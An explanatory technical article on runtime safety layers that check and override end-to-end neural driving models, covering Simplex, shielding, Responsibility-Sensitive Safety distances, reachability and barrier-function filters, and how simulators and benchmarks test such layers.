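# Runtime safety layers for learned autonomous driving models, and how to test the combination

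## What is a runtime safety layer, and why would a learned driving model need one?

A runtime safety layer is software that checks what an automated driving system is about to do while the car is moving, and blocks, corrects or replaces any output that would lead to danger. In a learned driving system, this output comes from an end-to-end driving model, a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. The layer sits between this network and the car's controls. It is usually far simpler than the network, and engineers can fit it around a frozen model, one whose trained weights are kept fixed. Aircraft and factory controllers had similar safety layers decades ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

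### How a driving model works and learns

The older way to build a self-driving car is a chain of modules. One finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth follows it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces the end-to-end approach to problems between the modules: engineers tune each one to its own target, and a perception module can score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning.

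An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping from inputs to driving output. Its inputs are camera images, often lidar and radar, the car's own motion, sometimes a map, and a route instruction such as "turn left". Some recent models also accept sentences. Early models output a steering angle. Most current research models output a trajectory, which is a series of future positions that an ordinary controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. Before the car follows a trajectory, a safety layer can check it for collisions and road departures. A steering command alone is harder to check because its effect depends on the car's speed and on how the controller responds.

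Most such models learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, or of an expert program in a simulator. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded scene is close to what the driver did. The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model drives, receives numerical rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. This normally happens in simulation, because a car that learns purely by trial and error has to collide repeatedly before it learns to avoid collisions (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022, *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*). Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning is less common than imitation in driving, and most useful as an addition to it, such as to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes.

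A model trained by plain imitation is weak at recovering from its own errors. The recordings show the road as a competent driver sees it, from the middle of the lane and at a sensible speed. Once the model is driving, its errors affect what it sees next. If the car drifts half a metre, the camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings. The model's next output is likely to be worse on this unfamiliar input, so the car drifts further, and the errors compound until it leaves its route or hits something.

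A model can match recordings closely and still leave the road because the number of bad steps can grow quadratically with the length of the drive. Suppose the model errs with a small probability ε at each step on familiar input and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. Every later step is then bad too, so a drive of T steps has about εT²/2 bad steps on average, compared with εT if errors were independent. At ten steps a second and one error in 10,000, a minute of driving has about 18 expected bad steps if errors compound and 0.06 if they are independent. Real models often do recover, so 18 is a pessimistic figure.

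Developers have partial remedies. ChauffeurNet, an influential planner from 2019, added deliberately disturbed versions of recorded drives to its training data to provide examples of steering back on course. Other developers train a camera-only model on the output of a simulated teacher that has access to every object's true position. This yields plentiful data, but the teacher may react to things the student can't see.

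### One control cycle

A safety layer acts inside the car's control loop, which repeats many times a second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that draws mainly on aerospace, describes a loop in which the model issues a desired command and the layer issues the actual one, based on the desired command and the current state of the car and its surroundings. The layer's first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to keep the actual command as close as possible to the desired one.

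It is not enough to ask whether the car is about to break a rule at this instant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, but no command can save it. A safe state is therefore one from which the car can still avoid every forbidden state later on. One common way to test for this uses the fallback, the action that the layer will take if it rejects the model's proposal, most often braking to a stop:

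1. The layer computes where the car would be one step later if it obeyed the model.
2. From that future position it simulates the fallback until the car stands still.
3. If the simulated stop hits nothing, the model's command passes unchanged.
4. If it does hit something, the layer discards the command and starts the fallback now.

The fallback in the last step is still available because the safety layer confirmed in the previous cycle that it would be, as it does with every approval.

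Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. A stationary truck is 21 metres ahead, and the model's command is to hold speed. The safety layer checks the command ten times a second. Holding speed until the next check would leave a gap of 19.5 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the layer allows it. At the next check, holding speed would leave only 18 metres, so the layer brakes instead, and the car stops 75 centimetres short of the truck. Designers use safe-distance formulas to set the larger margins needed for moving traffic, slippery roads and brake delays.

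An intervention is any moment when the layer changes what the model would have done. It is a false alarm if the model would have stayed safe on its own. The opposite error is a missed detection, where the layer leaves the model in control when it should have intervened.

### Four kinds of layer

Researchers use the names loosely, and Hobbs and colleagues call all of the designs "safety filters". The designs differ mainly in what they do with a proposal that fails the check.

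A monitor with a fallback switches control from the model to a second controller when it predicts trouble. Aksjonov and Kyrki built a simulated example for a left turn across oncoming traffic. A small network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons set the throttle while a conventional braking controller ran in parallel. Hand-written logic used both cars' positions and speeds, and the point where their paths cross, to decide when the braking controller should override the network. The network took numerical measurements rather than camera images as input, so it was not an end-to-end model, but the same switching method could be used with one.

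A switch must also return control after the fallback has taken over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again. If the module does this as soon as the alarm clears, the car may switch repeatedly between two controllers that drive differently. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) warn in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* that such frequent switching causes undesirable behaviour and reduces performance. A latched design avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until the car meets a separate release condition.

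A safety filter, in the narrower sense, picks the command closest to the model's that still satisfies the safety constraint, usually by minimising the squared distance between the two. If the model outputs five degrees of steering and only three are safe, the filter reduces the angle to three. The result is smoother than a switch, but the filter needs more computation and a mathematical description of how the car responds to each command.

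A shield works with a limited set of actions, such as "brake", "keep lane" or "turn". Its designers start from a formal statement of what must never happen and work out in advance which actions are acceptable in each situation. During driving, the shield either removes the unacceptable actions from the model's options or replaces an unacceptable choice with an acceptable one.

Online repair works on a whole plan. The layer edits the model's rejected trajectory until it passes. Zhou and colleagues' safety controller works similarly. It first simulates the model several steps ahead. If the forecast breaks a safety constraint, an optimiser adjusts the forecast to look for a safe continuation that keeps the model's immediate command. The controller replaces that command only if the optimiser finds no such continuation. Each stage adds computing time, and the delay is longest in the dangerous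 cases. Online repair leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas the "policy repair" in the paper's title changes them by using the interventions as new training data.

### Simplex and shielding

The pairing of a trusted simple controller with an untrusted complex one goes back to the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed it for factories that kept outdated software because any upgrade might stop the line. Redundant computers that vote on each output didn't solve this problem, because the old version would outvote an upgraded minority, while a single bug in an upgraded majority could bring everything down. Simplex let the new software run as long as the plant stayed within set limits, and a trusted unit took over if it didn't. In the demonstration, a personal computer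 balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gave the example of a fast but unproven program that sorts a list. A short verified routine confirms that the result is in order, and a slow, proven program sorts the list again if the result is wrong or late. No quick test can establish that a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks a weaker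 condition, which is whether the command would leave the system in a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a backup controller, based on the 747's well-tried control laws, can manage.

Shielding came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a safety rule in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. It treats the two as a game in which the environment can make any move the model permits and the system must never reach a forbidden state. Solving the game gives the set of all states from which the system can always avoid the forbidden ones, and the shield permits only actions that stay inside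 that set. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and up to two litres flow in per second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. The second position works on a policy that has finished learning, including a frozen model. Their driving test was small, with a simulated car circling a block in a 480-by-480-pixel world and a shield that took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still hitting them at the end of training. But the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the simulator supplied this without error. The proof also no longer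 guarantees safety once the real environment does something that the shield's coarse model excludes. Later work has mostly made the method easier to apply. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a tool that computes a shield once, before training, in an ordinary Python script, though its demonstrations also take place in grid worlds.

### For and against a layer

The argument for a safety layer starts with the rarity of important failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite the aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test-drive each new version of a network for a billion hours, and ordinary driving recordings contain too few dangerous situations for imitation learning to cover them well. Formal proof is not available as a substitute for this testing. Guan and colleagues find that formal verification of large driving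 models lags far behind benchmark testing, and that most published safety gains are empirical.

A safety layer moves part of the burden of assuring safety to a component that people can inspect. The checker can be small because it only has to recognize danger, not judge comfort, efficiency or courtesy in traffic. It does not become harder to verify as the driving model grows, and engineers do not have to verify it again when the model changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the layer is meant to increase confidence in a system, not to justify using a main controller that nobody trusts.

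An automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of a runtime safety layer. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers had ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That order made sense, since one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

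Cars have this problem too. Guan and colleagues list abrupt braking, the risk of a rear-end collision when emergency braking triggers too often, and cars that stop moving because an overly conservative monitor rejects every way forward. A filter can also hide a poor planner's faults. Stopping is a more convenient fallback than any an aircraft has, but it is unsafe in a fast lane.

Perception is the harder problem. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the controller could observe the state of the system it controlled, which is reasonable for a pendulum. The F-16 system compares its predicted path with a stored map of terrain, which does not move. A driving layer has to detect pedestrians using cameras, lidar or radar. If it takes its list of objects from the same perception that feeds the model, a pedestrian missed by one is missed by both, and even a sound checking rule will approve a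 plan that hits the pedestrian. Separate sensing reduces that risk but makes the layer larger and harder to inspect.

### Do the two gains add up?

A developer can spend money on a better model, a safety layer, or both, but if the layer were ideal, doing both would not deliver the sum of the two safety gains. Hobbs and colleagues define an assured layer as one that guarantees safety whatever controller it surrounds, so a better model inside it would make the ride quicker and smoother but no safer. A layer that relies on imperfect sensors and guesses about other drivers cannot give that guarantee, so a better model could still improve safety.

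How much a layer adds to a better model depends on which crashes each one prevents. Suppose a model alone would cause ten crashes over some long distance, and the layer has a coverage of 60 per cent, meaning that it prevents six of them. A better model without the layer would cause five. If the better model reduces crashes of every kind evenly, the layer still prevents 60 per cent of the remaining five, and two remain. If the better model removes only crashes that the layer would have prevented, four remain, the same number as with the old model and the layer. If it removes the four that the layer misses and one other, none remain. Tests of the layer on the old model and of the better model on its own would give the same results in all three cases.

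## How does the layer decide that a planned manoeuvre is unsafe?

The test a layer applies to the model's output limits which crashes the layer can prevent. The test is simple when a stationary truck is ahead, because the car only has to be able to stop within the gap. Moving traffic makes it harder, since a plan that is safe if the car in front keeps its speed may be fatal if that car brakes. Most tests therefore check whether the car could still avoid a crash if other road users behaved badly, within limits the designer sets. Other monitors measure how uncertain the network is, rather than how dangerous its plan is.

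### A minimum following distance

No car can be sure of avoiding every crash unless it stays parked. On a busy motorway, for example, a car in the middle lane can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set the weaker goal that the car should never cause a crash. Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns the legal "duty of care" into formulas for common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

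The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance. Call the rear car's speed v and the front car's speed w. The distance follows from one worst case:

1. The front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the designer expects of it. It travels w²/2B before it stops.
2. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. It may even be accelerating at a during that time, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
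3. The rear car then brakes at b, a rate it can be sure of achieving, and travels another (v + aρ)²/2b.

The gap at the start has to exceed the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula compares only the two stopping points, but it also rules out a collision before the cars stop. The proof assumes that B is larger than b, so if the two cars ever reach the same speed while both are braking, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

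Suppose the rear car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the front car at 10. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres while responding and 25.6 metres while braking. The front car covers 6.25 metres while braking, so the minimum distance between them is 7.75 + 25.6 − 6.25 = 27.1 metres. If the rear car can only be relied on to brake at 4 metres per second squared, its braking distance rises to 32 metres and the minimum distance to 33.5.

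When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the condition is useful at runtime because it contains only present speeds and positions, yet a theorem links it to future safety. RSS also fits the Simplex design, since the switching logic can check the distance and the trusted controller can carry out the proper response. With many cars nearby, the layer can treat each one separately and obey the strictest of the resulting acceleration limits, which keeps the computation small. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use a similar stopping margin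 to limit the throttle and brake commands of a frozen model.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that its following distance prevents collisions along the direction of travel. But that distance depends on assumed values, including how hard the car ahead can brake, which the rear car can't know. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 metres, and a rear car that started at the minimum distance and took the full stopping distance it was allowed would hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should fix such values, because they amount to a decision about what drivers may assume of each other.

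The other difficulty is coverage, because each RSS rule applies to one kind of scene, such as following, merging or crossing, and needs its own proof. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort. Until it exists, a layer can enforce the rules it has, but it can't check the model's manoeuvres in other scenes.

### Reachable sets and a stored way out

A more general approach computes every position that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds. A car's reachable set is the set of all states it could be in at a given moment, starting from any state that fits the measurements and using any acceleration and steering within its limits. Projecting this set onto the road gives the area the car might occupy. A plan passes if the space the automated car would take up, including a margin for tracking errors, never overlaps any of these areas.

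*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) limits the patches of road that other cars could occupy by assuming that their drivers obey traffic rules. Under this assumption, cars don't reverse in their lane, enter oncoming lanes or accelerate beyond a set speed. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the layer stops assuming that rule for that driver only.

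The patches still grow fast. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, its possible positions span 5 metres of lane after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three, ignoring any speed cap. A layer that required a whole ten-second plan to be safe against every possibility would reject nearly every plan in dense traffic.

The solution is to verify only the beginning of the model's plan and attach an escape manoeuvre to it. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) describes how. The layer finds the latest point on the plan at which the car could still avoid a collision, then computes a fail-safe trajectory from there. On this trajectory, the car brakes or swerves to avoid all the patches of road that other road users could legally reach. The car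 may follow the model's plan only if this computation succeeds. The layer then stores the fail-safe trajectory and tries to compute a new one further along the next plan. If it finds none in time, the car executes the stored one. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, so it has a verified escape in every cycle.

The fail-safe trajectory must also end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Finding all such states exactly takes too long for a moving car, so in related work Pek and Althoff compute a subset of them, in time that grows linearly with the number of road users. The subset contains states from which the car can either stop behind the vehicle ahead or swerve fully into the next lane.

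Swerving matters because it can often prevent a collision when it is too late to stop. With the settings in Pek and Althoff's experiments, a car at 15 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle and about 19 to change lanes around it. When the next lane is free, a layer that can only brake has to intervene about 14 metres earlier than one that can also change lanes.

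Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam vehicle in its lane, and the layer stopped it just short. In other experiments, the car swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The car stayed safe every time. These results are good evidence that a real vehicle can follow the trajectories and that the computation is fast enough, at under 40 milliseconds. They are much weaker evidence about perception, because the experimenters simulated how the other car and the pedestrian moved. The method doesn't depend on the type of planner it checks. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of verification to driving decisions from a large language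 model.

### Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A control barrier function condenses safety into one number, h, which the layer calculates from the present state. It is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The layer allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it never passes zero. If the condition is linear in the command, finding the permitted command closest to the model's is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

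In the stationary truck example, the car is travelling at v = 15 metres per second and can brake at up to b = 6 metres per second squared. Let h be the gap minus the braking distance, v²/2b. The condition then limits the car's acceleration to at most −6 + 6γh/15, so the filter brakes fully when h is zero and does not intervene when h is large. The designer sets γ to choose between early, mild braking and late, sharp braking. With γ at 1 per second, the filter starts to slow the car at a gap of 33.75 metres, gently at first. With γ at 5, it starts at 21.75 metres and brakes much more sharply.

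Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap alone would not work, because its rate of change depends on the car's speed and not directly on its acceleration, so the condition would put no limit on the throttle or brake. For a single truck, the fix is to subtract the braking distance, but there is no such simple formula for a car cornering near the limit of its tyres. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, add that standard barrier filters use only the current state, so they can intervene abruptly or run into trouble a few seconds later.

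Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the boundary instead of relying on a designer to guess it. It starts from a function ℓ that measures the present margin, such as the distance to the edge of the road. It then calculates a value V for every state:

V(x) = the largest achievable value of the smallest ℓ along the way

V is the smallest margin the car will have over the coming seconds if it drives as well as it can. If V is negative, no sequence of commands can keep the car safe. The usual filter lets the model drive while V is well above zero and applies the best escape command when V is near zero. For the stationary truck and a car that can only brake, V reaches zero exactly where the gap equals the braking distance, so this method and the barrier function set the same safety limit.

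The amount of computation needed to find V grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Dallas and colleagues use eight for a racing car, including its speed, sideslip and wheel angle. A grid with 50 values for each would have about 39 trillion points, and every other vehicle would add more dimensions. They therefore train a neural network to approximate V. Accuracy matters most at the boundary, so they calculate trajectories that only just stay on the track and add these to the training data. The resulting filter runs in about three milliseconds and failed less often than one trained without the extra trajectories. But the original guarantee no longer holds when V is approximate. The filter intervenes too late if the approximation is too high near the boundary, and unnecessarily if it is too low. The test track was an empty oval, so the car did not have to predict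 what other drivers would do.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan each time the model proposes a command. Let u₀ be the command the car will actually receive and u₁ to u_N the commands that would follow it. The filter looks for the whole sequence at once, and solves this problem:

minimise (u₀ − model's command)², such that every predicted state is safe and the last one lies in a set where the car can stay safe

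If the model's command can begin such a sequence, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that can. The car executes only u₀ and keeps the rest of the sequence as a backup in case the next search fails. The simpler check described earlier, which simulates one fixed braking manoeuvre, rejects every command after which braking would be insufficient. A predictive filter can approve some of those commands because it may find a swerve, or a mixture of swerving and braking, that avoids the danger.

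*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) applies the idea to traffic. Its backup plans end in a safe set and avoid every position that another car could reach by accelerating or braking to its limits within the traffic rules. It also covers the time between two prediction steps by drawing a rectangle around the positions at both steps. The method is similar to Pek and Althoff's, since both keep a verified backup plan. The main difference is that a predictive filter adjusts a rejected command, whereas the basic reachability scheme switches to the stored manoeuvre.

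This flexibility takes more computing time. Allowing swerves around obstacles also makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a solver can fail to find a backup that exists, and the layer then intervenes unnecessarily. The prediction also relies on a model of the car, and a backup that works on dry asphalt may not work on ice.

The form of the correction can matter as much as the test that triggers it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared safety mechanisms on simulated robot arms that had learned three tasks from human demonstrations. Without any safety mechanism, the arms completed 91 per cent of attempts. With a barrier-function filter that pushed them off their path to avoid a moving object, they completed 4 per cent. With a filter that only slowed or stopped them along their planned path, they completed about 70 per cent. Römer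 and colleagues attribute the difference to the arms being pushed into positions that their training never covered. Cars differ from robot arms, but a driving model trained by imitation has the same weakness.

### Monitors that measure doubt

All of the tests so far start from the list of surrounding objects. Monitors of uncertainty or unfamiliar input instead examine the network that produces the list. They calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score may be the network's own confidence, the disagreement between several separately trained networks, or the distance between the current image and the training images.

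The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes several situations that such monitors should catch. In one, a dog crosses the road in front of a network whose training data had no category for dogs. In others, fog or a faulty sensor degrades the image, a truck lies on its side, or someone has painted lines on the road to deceive the system. The right reaction depends on the cause. A backup sensor may help with a noisy image, but it can't make the network classify the dog correctly, because the network has no category for dogs.

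Neural networks are often confidently wrong, so their raw confidence is a poor way to detect errors. Measuring how unfamiliar the input is doesn't fully solve this, because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, unfamiliar data can be harmless and familiar data can be unsafe. A strange roadside advertisement may look like nothing in the training set and have no effect on the driving, while the network may miss a pedestrian who looks entirely familiar. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, not by how well they recognise unusual images.

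A wrong prediction is often harmless, as when a network mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry. Dangerous errors are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these while raising an alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It will produce about 111 false alarms for every real one. Slowing down or widening the margins in the distance formulas therefore makes more sense than stopping the car at every alarm. Some newer layers learn to estimate danger directly.

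### What a guarantee depends on

RSS, reachable sets, barrier functions and predictive filters can all come with proofs that the car will not cause a collision if its perception of its surroundings is accurate to within a stated error, it responds to commands as the equations predict, and other road users stay within the behaviour assumed for them. If the car causes a crash despite a correctly built layer, at least one of these conditions must have failed. The rate at which the conditions fail is therefore an upper limit on the rate of these crashes. This failure rate can't be derived from the proofs, so it has to be measured on real roads.

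The layer can allow for small perception errors by assuming the worst case. In the RSS example, if the sensors can misjudge the gap by up to one metre and the front car's speed by up to half a metre per second, the required distance grows from 27.1 to about 28.7 metres. No such margin helps if the system fails to detect a car at all. Pek and Althoff assume that the system detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and Römer and colleagues assume that errors in measured positions are bounded.

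The condition on other people's behaviour is partly a legal choice. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define "legal safety" as never causing an accident while others do anything that traffic rules allow. The guarantee could therefore hold even if a driver ran a red light and badly hurt a passenger. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other drivers may not follow its common-sense rules, but their own proof has a similar limit. The advantage of their method over RSS is that it covers many more legal manoeuvres and can widen its prediction for a driver who has already broken a traffic rule.

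Published claims of safety also vary in strength. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* tabulates 29 earlier studies of driving systems trained by reinforcement learning. Only four of these systems guarantee safety indefinitely, and all four choose from a short list of actions instead of steering and braking freely. Others guarantee safety for a single time step, for the length of the plan, or with a certain probability. Several offer no guarantee because they rely on a single forecast of what other drivers will do, which may be wrong.

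### The price of a wider margin

A designer who distrusts an assumption can replace it with a more pessimistic one, but the layer will then reject more manoeuvres that would have ended safely. Suppose both cars in the RSS example travel at 15 metres per second, and the model keeps a steady following distance of 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds.

| Assumption | Required gap | Does the model's gap pass? |
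|---|---|---|
| Original values | 19.3 m | Yes |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 25.7 m | No |
| Response takes 1 second | 30.8 m | No |
| Front car could stop instantly | 33.4 m | No |

The model drives identically in all four rows. In the last three, the layer would keep braking until the gap had widened, and on a crowded road another car might move into the gap and make the layer brake again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the last case as treating every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

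The choice of fallback has a similar effect. A gentle stop is easier on passengers and the driver behind, but it takes longer, so the layer has to predict further ahead and the areas of road that might be occupied grow. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution.

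Pek and Althoff measured how often their layer would interfere in ordinary traffic. They recorded a human driving a BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, then ran the layer on the recordings as if the driver's inputs were a model's plan. In the drive with the most interventions, verification failed in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64 per cent. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or because the sensors were very uncertain. They judged the other 54 unjustified. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

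These numbers are low for such a cautious method, though a recording can't show how the traffic would have reacted to the braking. The count also depends on what "justified" means. Pek and Althoff report no collisions on these drives, so all 101 interventions were false alarms if the term covers any intervention where the driver would have stayed safe anyway.

False alarms also had causes other than wide margins. In 14 of the 54 unjustified cases, the solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory, and in 7 a car had driven off the edge of the map into a parking area. The remaining 33 occurred because the prediction didn't include right-of-way rules, so the layer allowed for oncoming drivers turning across the car's path when they should have waited. Adding those rules would remove most of the false alarms, but the guarantee would then also depend on oncoming drivers giving way.

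## What can simulators and benchmark scores show about a model with a safety layer?

A simulator can show what happens after the car brakes, because the scene continues from wherever the car ends up. Recorded drives like Pek and Althoff's can't show this. The result is only as good as the simulated camera images, the simulated drivers' behaviour and the scoring formula. Researchers built most of these benchmarks to rank models without a safety layer, and some of the scores go down when a layer prevents a crash.

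### Why a recording is not enough

An open-loop test feeds the model a recorded drive and compares each plan with what the human driver did. Nothing the model or the layer does affects the next frame. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the layer brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After two seconds the car would have covered 18 metres, while the human in the recording held speed and covered 30. The test records an error of 12 metres whether the layer braked for a pedestrian or a shadow. The next frame still shows the road from the human's position, so the test can't show whether the danger passed, how the model handled driving slowly in moving traffic, or whether the car started moving again.

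Distance from the human's path is a poor measure even for a model without a safety layer. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, are simple straight driving. A small network with no view of the road matched the best published errors on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's own motion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared distance from the human's path with closed-loop results for seven models and found no significant relationship. UniAD, an end-to-end model, had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst closed-loop score.

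Recordings are still useful for counting alarms, as Pek and Althoff did. Because recordings contain real sensor data, a developer can also use them to check which objects the layer fails to detect.

### Four seconds of NAVSIM, and what comes after

NAVSIM is a compromise between replaying a recording and simulating a drive. The model receives real camera and lidar data once and plans the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and it checks for collisions, road departures and lack of progress. The test set excludes easy scenes. On unfiltered data, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79 per cent, against 91 for human drivers. On the filtered data, it scored 22 and the humans 95.

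A safety layer can be tested in NAVSIM if it replaces the model's plan before the four seconds begin. The benchmark can then show, on real images, whether the layer replaces a colliding plan with a safe one. It can't show a second intervention or the return of control to the model. The second version adds a follow-up stage with synthetic images that depend on the first plan (*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues object in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that even with this stage, the model never revises a plan while it is driving.

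The nuPlan simulator, which uses the same recordings, lets a planner revise its plans as the scene unfolds. Other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow a formula that makes them brake for whatever is ahead. nuPlan supplies a map and the true position of every object, but no images. These inputs suit a layer made of explicit distance rules. However, an end-to-end model can't run in nuPlan, and a layer tested there is never tested on a pedestrian that the sensors missed.

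Wang and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score ranks models in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But in *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once a run lasted longer than the plan the model had learned to produce. They tested models trained on NAVSIM's data in runs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds, using a platform that loads scenes from several datasets and runs them in closed loop with replayed, reactive or deliberately hostile traffic.

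Zhao and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The images in a new simulator look different from the training images, and correcting the network's internal features recovered much of the resulting performance loss. The larger cause was that the models had been trained to produce a whole plan that looks good against a fixed recording, whereas a car in traffic carries out only the start of each plan before making another. In reactive traffic, the three models completed between 46 and 77 per cent of their routes.

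The correlation of 0.90 is therefore weak support for testing a layer in NAVSIM. It comes from models whose closed-loop scores range from 46 to 89, and a benchmark that can rank models that far apart may still miss a layer's effect on any one of them. Much of that effect, good or bad, comes after the first four seconds.

### CARLA's simulated towns

CARLA is a simulator built on a game engine. It draws new images as the car moves, and other road users react to the car. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses CARLA to create 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one hazard. The short routes make it clear which hazard caused a failure, but they leave little room to observe repeated interventions by the safety layer.

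Models usually train on the same kinds of hazard that they later face in such tests. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this weakness with 100 matched pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a familiar CARLA hazard. The other has the same location and traffic with a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven learned models had a success rate that was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes. A rule-based program with access to the true object positions succeeded on 95 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them can be driven safely.

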